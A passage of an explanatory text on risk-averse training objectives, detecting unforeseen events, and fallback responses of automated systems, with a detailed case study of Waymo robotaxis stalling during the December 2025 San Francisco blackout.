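Giving more weight to large losses also gives more weight to mistakes in the data. Suppose 1% of the labels in a training set are wrong, and a model confidently gives the right answer to every example. Its worst 1% of losses all come from the wrong labels. Training this model with CVaR over the worst 1% would use only the mislabelled examples, while CVaR over the worst 5% would give them a fifth of the weight. Li and colleagues show the same effect with positive tilts, which pull a model towards outliers.

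Holland and Tanabe mention a compromise that emphasises difficult cases but ignores the most extreme ones. Like trimming, it may discard real disasters along with errors.

Training against the worst cases also makes forecasts less reliable. Suppose an event occurs in 1% of cases that all look alike, and a model must give its probability. A forecast of 1%, the true rate, minimises the average negative log-likelihood, but a forecast of 20% minimises the CVaR over the worst 5%, because the event makes up a fifth of those cases. Using the 20% forecast in the alarm formula, which already accounts for the harm of a miss, would count that harm twice and raise far too many alarms. It is usually better to train a forecasting model to give accurate probabilities and to apply any extra caution when deciding how to act on them.

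Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, study this problem more generally. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They conclude that CVaR improves calibration on high-loss cases but worsens it on the others.

Their own simulation gave more favourable results. In a population of 5,000, 20% had a disease, and a simple model predicted who had it. Switching from average loss to CVaR reduced the calibration error for the whole population from 6.4% to 3.7%, so the theoretical trade-off need not make the overall figure worse. Among people with the disease, the error fell from 21% to 7.5%, but that comparison is flawed. A correct estimate that someone has a 60% chance of being ill looks too low if the test includes only people who turned out to be ill.

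### When reweighting changes little

These objectives may affect flexible models less than simple ones. If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, its worst 5% of losses are also close to zero, which leaves little for CVaR to improve. Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of importance weights fades with long training is consistent with this, although they studied fixed weights, not CVaR.

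CVaR also gives no reason to choose a different model when all mistakes count equally. If each error has a loss of 1 and each correct answer a loss of 0, a model with 1% errors has a CVaR of 0.2 over the worst 5%, and one with 2% errors has a CVaR of 0.4. A model with fewer errors never has a higher CVaR. Holland and Tanabe report a more general version of this result. To benefit from CVaR, developers need a loss that distinguishes disastrous errors from minor ones, but negative log-likelihood mainly distinguishes surprising examples from predictable ones.

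Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem of perfect fit because the model keeps producing new answers, so it can't memorise a fixed set of correct ones. This may be why risk-averse training clearly changed the language models' behaviour in the experiments above.

### Events missing from the data

None of these objectives creates data on events that never occurred. In the guard example, a learner whose sample contains no event learns not to guard, even under a more cautious objective. Not guarding has a loss of 0 in every sampled case, so its CVaR and largest loss are also 0.

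Robust optimisation based on divergences has the same limit. Deo explains that the set of distributions it considers excludes any that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the original distribution. If the original distribution is just the sample, no distribution in the set can include an outcome missing from the sample. A Wasserstein set does allow new outcomes, because it can move probability a short distance from recorded ones. It might include a flood slightly higher than any on record, but someone would still have to work out how much damage that flood would do.

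Searching a language model's outputs for bad answers can uncover failures that nobody has seen before. The search still depends on the prompts that developers supply and on a reward model that detects harm. If the reward model gives a high score to a new kind of harmful answer, the search will miss it, and training may make that answer more likely.

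## Responding to events nobody anticipated

No training objective can prepare a system specifically for an event that is missing from its data and that its designers never considered. When such an event happens, the system or its operators have to notice that conditions have changed, limit the damage and then learn to work in the new conditions, and any of these steps can fail. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis passed most of the dark traffic lights they met without a long delay, but a precaution for doubtful cases left many of the taxis stopped in traffic.

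### Noticing that conditions have changed

Some changes are obvious, such as a sensor going dead or a temperature far outside its usual range. Others are harder to notice because every reading looks normal. Low traffic at a mast, for example, could mean a flood or a quiet night. In the analysis by Matthiesen and colleagues, such an event changes only how often familiar readings occur, so no single reading reveals it.

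A monitor can detect such a change by accumulating evidence. If a reading $o$ has frequency $p(o)$ in normal conditions and $q(o)$ after the event, each independent reading adds an average of

$$\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

nats of evidence that the event has happened. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again.) Suppose that a mast normally reports low traffic in 10% of its readings, and that the odds against a flood are ten million to one. The monitor then needs about 16 nats before a flood is as likely as not.

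| Low-traffic readings after the flood | Evidence per reading | Readings needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.51 nats | about 32 |
| 12% | 0.0021 nats | about 7,700 |
| 10% | none | no number is enough |

This calculation requires a figure for how common low traffic is after a flood, and nobody can supply such a figure for an event they haven't thought of. The monitor can still test whether the readings depart from normal, but that usually takes longer, and a public holiday could also cause a departure.

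The order of the readings can also help. Traffic that halves within a minute is more suspicious than traffic that declines over an evening, even if both end at the same level. But as Matthiesen and colleagues point out, deep learning typically treats training examples as independent, which discards their order. Designers could also add a measurement that separates the two states, such as the water level, but only if they anticipate floods.

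Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) explains that a controller may compensate for a fault until it no longer can. A pump that works harder to offset a slow leak keeps the pressure normal, so an operator who watches only the pressure sees nothing wrong. Bainbridge recommends monitoring for unusual changes of this kind and designing automatic systems to fail obviously.

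### Stopping, asking a person or continuing

A system that detects trouble without knowing the cause has three main options.

| Response | What it requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state in which it is safe to remain | The stopped system blocks others or withdraws a service they need |
| Ask a person | A working connection and someone who is free and understands the situation | Too many requests arrive at once, or the person lacks practice |
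| Continue in a reduced mode | Some part of the task that is still safe | The event has affected that part too |

Bainbridge argues that a plant should shut down automatically if that is simple and inexpensive. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system must keep it stable. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says the plant should not be built.

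Driverless cars usually respond to uncertainty by slowing down or stopping. The aim is to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, a standard that classifies driving automation. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects reports of stops that caused trouble. About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars that had pulled over in severe weather partly blocked traffic, and in 2026 a car that stopped near a fatal shooting obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The cases come from news reports and public records, so they can't establish how often stopping does harm.

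Moving out of the way can be worse than staying stopped. In 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith reasons that a car that waits for remote help in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard. Level 3 systems rely on a person to take over, whereas level 4 systems must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on their own.

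A reduced mode avoids some of these problems. After an earthquake, a mobile network could carry emergency calls and refuse video. A taxi could finish its current trip slowly and accept no new passengers. Designers must decide in advance which functions are essential, but that is usually easier than predicting everything that might disrupt them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility, PG&E, said the significant outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Many traffic lights went dark, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home.

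Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, which its cars treat as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But a car may also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for the answer. The assistant advises the car without taking control of it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

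Waymo (2026) described most of what happened next in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The 5:46 p.m. message comes from Mass Transit (2026).

- **From noon:** Some traffic lights were already dark, but for several hours the cars had no notable problems with them.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began recalling some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections.
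- **5:46 p.m.:** Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.
- **The next day:** Service resumed, except in areas that still had no power.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, most crossings would have involved no such stop.

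Some of the stops were still serious. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which fits Waymo's percentage. (SFCTA also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops.) City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

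At first, outsiders could only guess why the cars had stopped. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile phone service. Smith suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's own account points to an overloaded queue, but the company was slow to release the data behind it. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January Waymo declined to tell regulators how many stops there had been, citing trade secrets. It disclosed the number three weeks later.

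Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that a blackout is "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Smith and a colleague had also called for emergency plans that prepared for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

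The failure was therefore foreseeable. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic signals but not how thousands of them would affect its support staff. A list of threats that included a city-wide blackout, followed by a realistic drill, might well have exposed this problem, although Matthiesen and colleagues distrust such lists.

### A support team sized for independent requests

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how many staff they need, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies it to remote help for vehicles. Let $A$ be the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If requests arrive independently and $N$ assistants are on duty, with $N$ larger than $A$, the chance that a request has to wait is

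$$P_{\text{wait}}=\frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\,\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!}+\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\,\dfrac{N}{N-A}}.$$

Suppose that 600 cars each need help once an hour and that each request takes an assistant one minute, so $A$ is 10. With 20 assistants, only about 0.4% of requests have to wait, and those wait six seconds on average. The company seems to have plenty of staff.

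Suppose a blackout makes each of 600 cars ask for help after every six minutes of driving. At first the cars send 100 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off after about 20 minutes. By then about 460 cars are standing still, and each waits 23 minutes for an answer. The real figures for the San Francisco blackout were different, but the mechanism is the same. A support team sized for rare, independent requests can't cope with one event that affects every car at once.

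Stopped cars can also block one another, as Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately.

One remedy is to have more people available. Cummings wants the US government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the example, keeping up would take at least 86 assistants, more than four times the usual number. A larger emergency could make this impractical. In the lockdown study's scenario, 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at the same time, and the United States has only 19,072. Each person could help several cars at once, but *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a user study of remote help at roadworks, found that even alert, rested operators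 could do this only within limits.

Waymo instead reduced the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and a product director told a hearing that cars that meet dark lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also receives an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. A single broken light and a city-wide blackout look the same to a car at a dark signal, but Waymo can tell them apart by counting requests across the whole fleet.

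The change also removes checks meant to stop cars from crossing when it was unsafe, and a blackout makes traffic less predictable. Whether this is wise depends on how often the assistants used to tell cars to wait.

### People who seldom intervene

A large enough support team can still fail if its members are out of practice. Bainbridge's central point is that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while removing the routine work that kept them skilled. Someone who takes over from an automatic system needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner.

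Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge describes people who controlled plants by hand and arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm must act on much less information. Operators can't solve this by watching the display constantly, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

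Simulators can help operators maintain their skills, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies, partly by having trainees handle faults that only the trainer knows about. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Waymo's assistants work differently from the plant operators and pilots in the studies Bainbridge draws on. They regularly answer routine questions, so they should stay practised at those. During the blackout, the company seems to have lacked capacity more than skill. Lack of practice could become a bigger problem as the cars improve, because each fix that removes routine questions leaves the assistants with fewer and stranger ones. The people who decide when to suspend service across a city are already more like the operators Bainbridge describes.

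### Learning during operation

After a lasting change, such as an earthquake that destroys part of a network, a system can stop or ask for help, but it eventually has to work in the new conditions. Developers typically stop training a deep-learning model before they put it into use. To adapt, the model would have to keep learning during operation, as Matthiesen and colleagues recommend.

Existing methods respond poorly to events nobody anticipated. A 2022 study found that two widely used reinforcement-learning methods, Deep Q-Network and Proximal Policy Optimization, could not adapt to severe changes in their surroundings. The study's remedy, reactive exploration, detects a change and then makes the system try out actions to see what they do, which inevitably leads to some mistakes.

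Suppose a flood forces a network to choose between two new settings, one of which connects 90% of calls and the other 60%. The network tries each on 50 calls, which is usually enough to identify the better one. It loses about 25 of the 100 calls, compared with about 10 if it had used the better setting throughout. The 15 extra lost calls would matter little on an ordinary day, but during a rescue one of them could be a request for an ambulance. Matthiesen and colleagues add that current exploration methods need a lot of data, and that letting a complex AI system experiment freely may be undesirable for safety reasons.

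Designers can reduce the danger by allowing only reversible actions or by testing new responses in a simulator. In a fleet whose copies share a flaw, one copy can try a response first, and the others can learn from the result before adopting it. But an unforeseen event may make the simulator inaccurate or make a reversible action irreversible.

Knowledge that remains true after the event reduces the number of experiments needed. Let $O_t$ be the system's observation at time $t$ and $u(O_t)$ some features of it. With $p$ for probabilities before the event and $q$ for those after it, what the system has learned about these features carries over if

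$$p(O_{t+1}\mid u(O_t))=q(O_{t+1}\mid u(O_t)).$$

Matthiesen and colleagues interpret such features as causes. For instance, a network may learn that low traffic means it is late at night, which may not hold during a flood. It may also learn that signals weaken with distance, which is still true in a flood. The network could use this to predict how well a more distant mast would serve the district, without testing it on real callers.

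This is more a direction for research than a ready method. The paper acknowledges that methods for discovering causes are in their infancy, and that conventional training is unlikely to uncover those causes. A system also can't determine in advance, with certainty, which relations an unforeseen event will leave intact. It still has to try some actions in the new conditions, so faster computers alone can't make it adapt quickly.

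After the blackout, Waymo's staff worked out what had gone wrong and sent the cars an update. Fixing problems afterwards avoids experiments in traffic, but it helps only if the next event resembles the last one. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of the company's cars ran out of charge on 4 July 2026 and blocked San Francisco traffic. In November, several more stalled during heavy rain. Waymo then suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The forecast gave the company time to take its cars off the road, which an earthquake would not.
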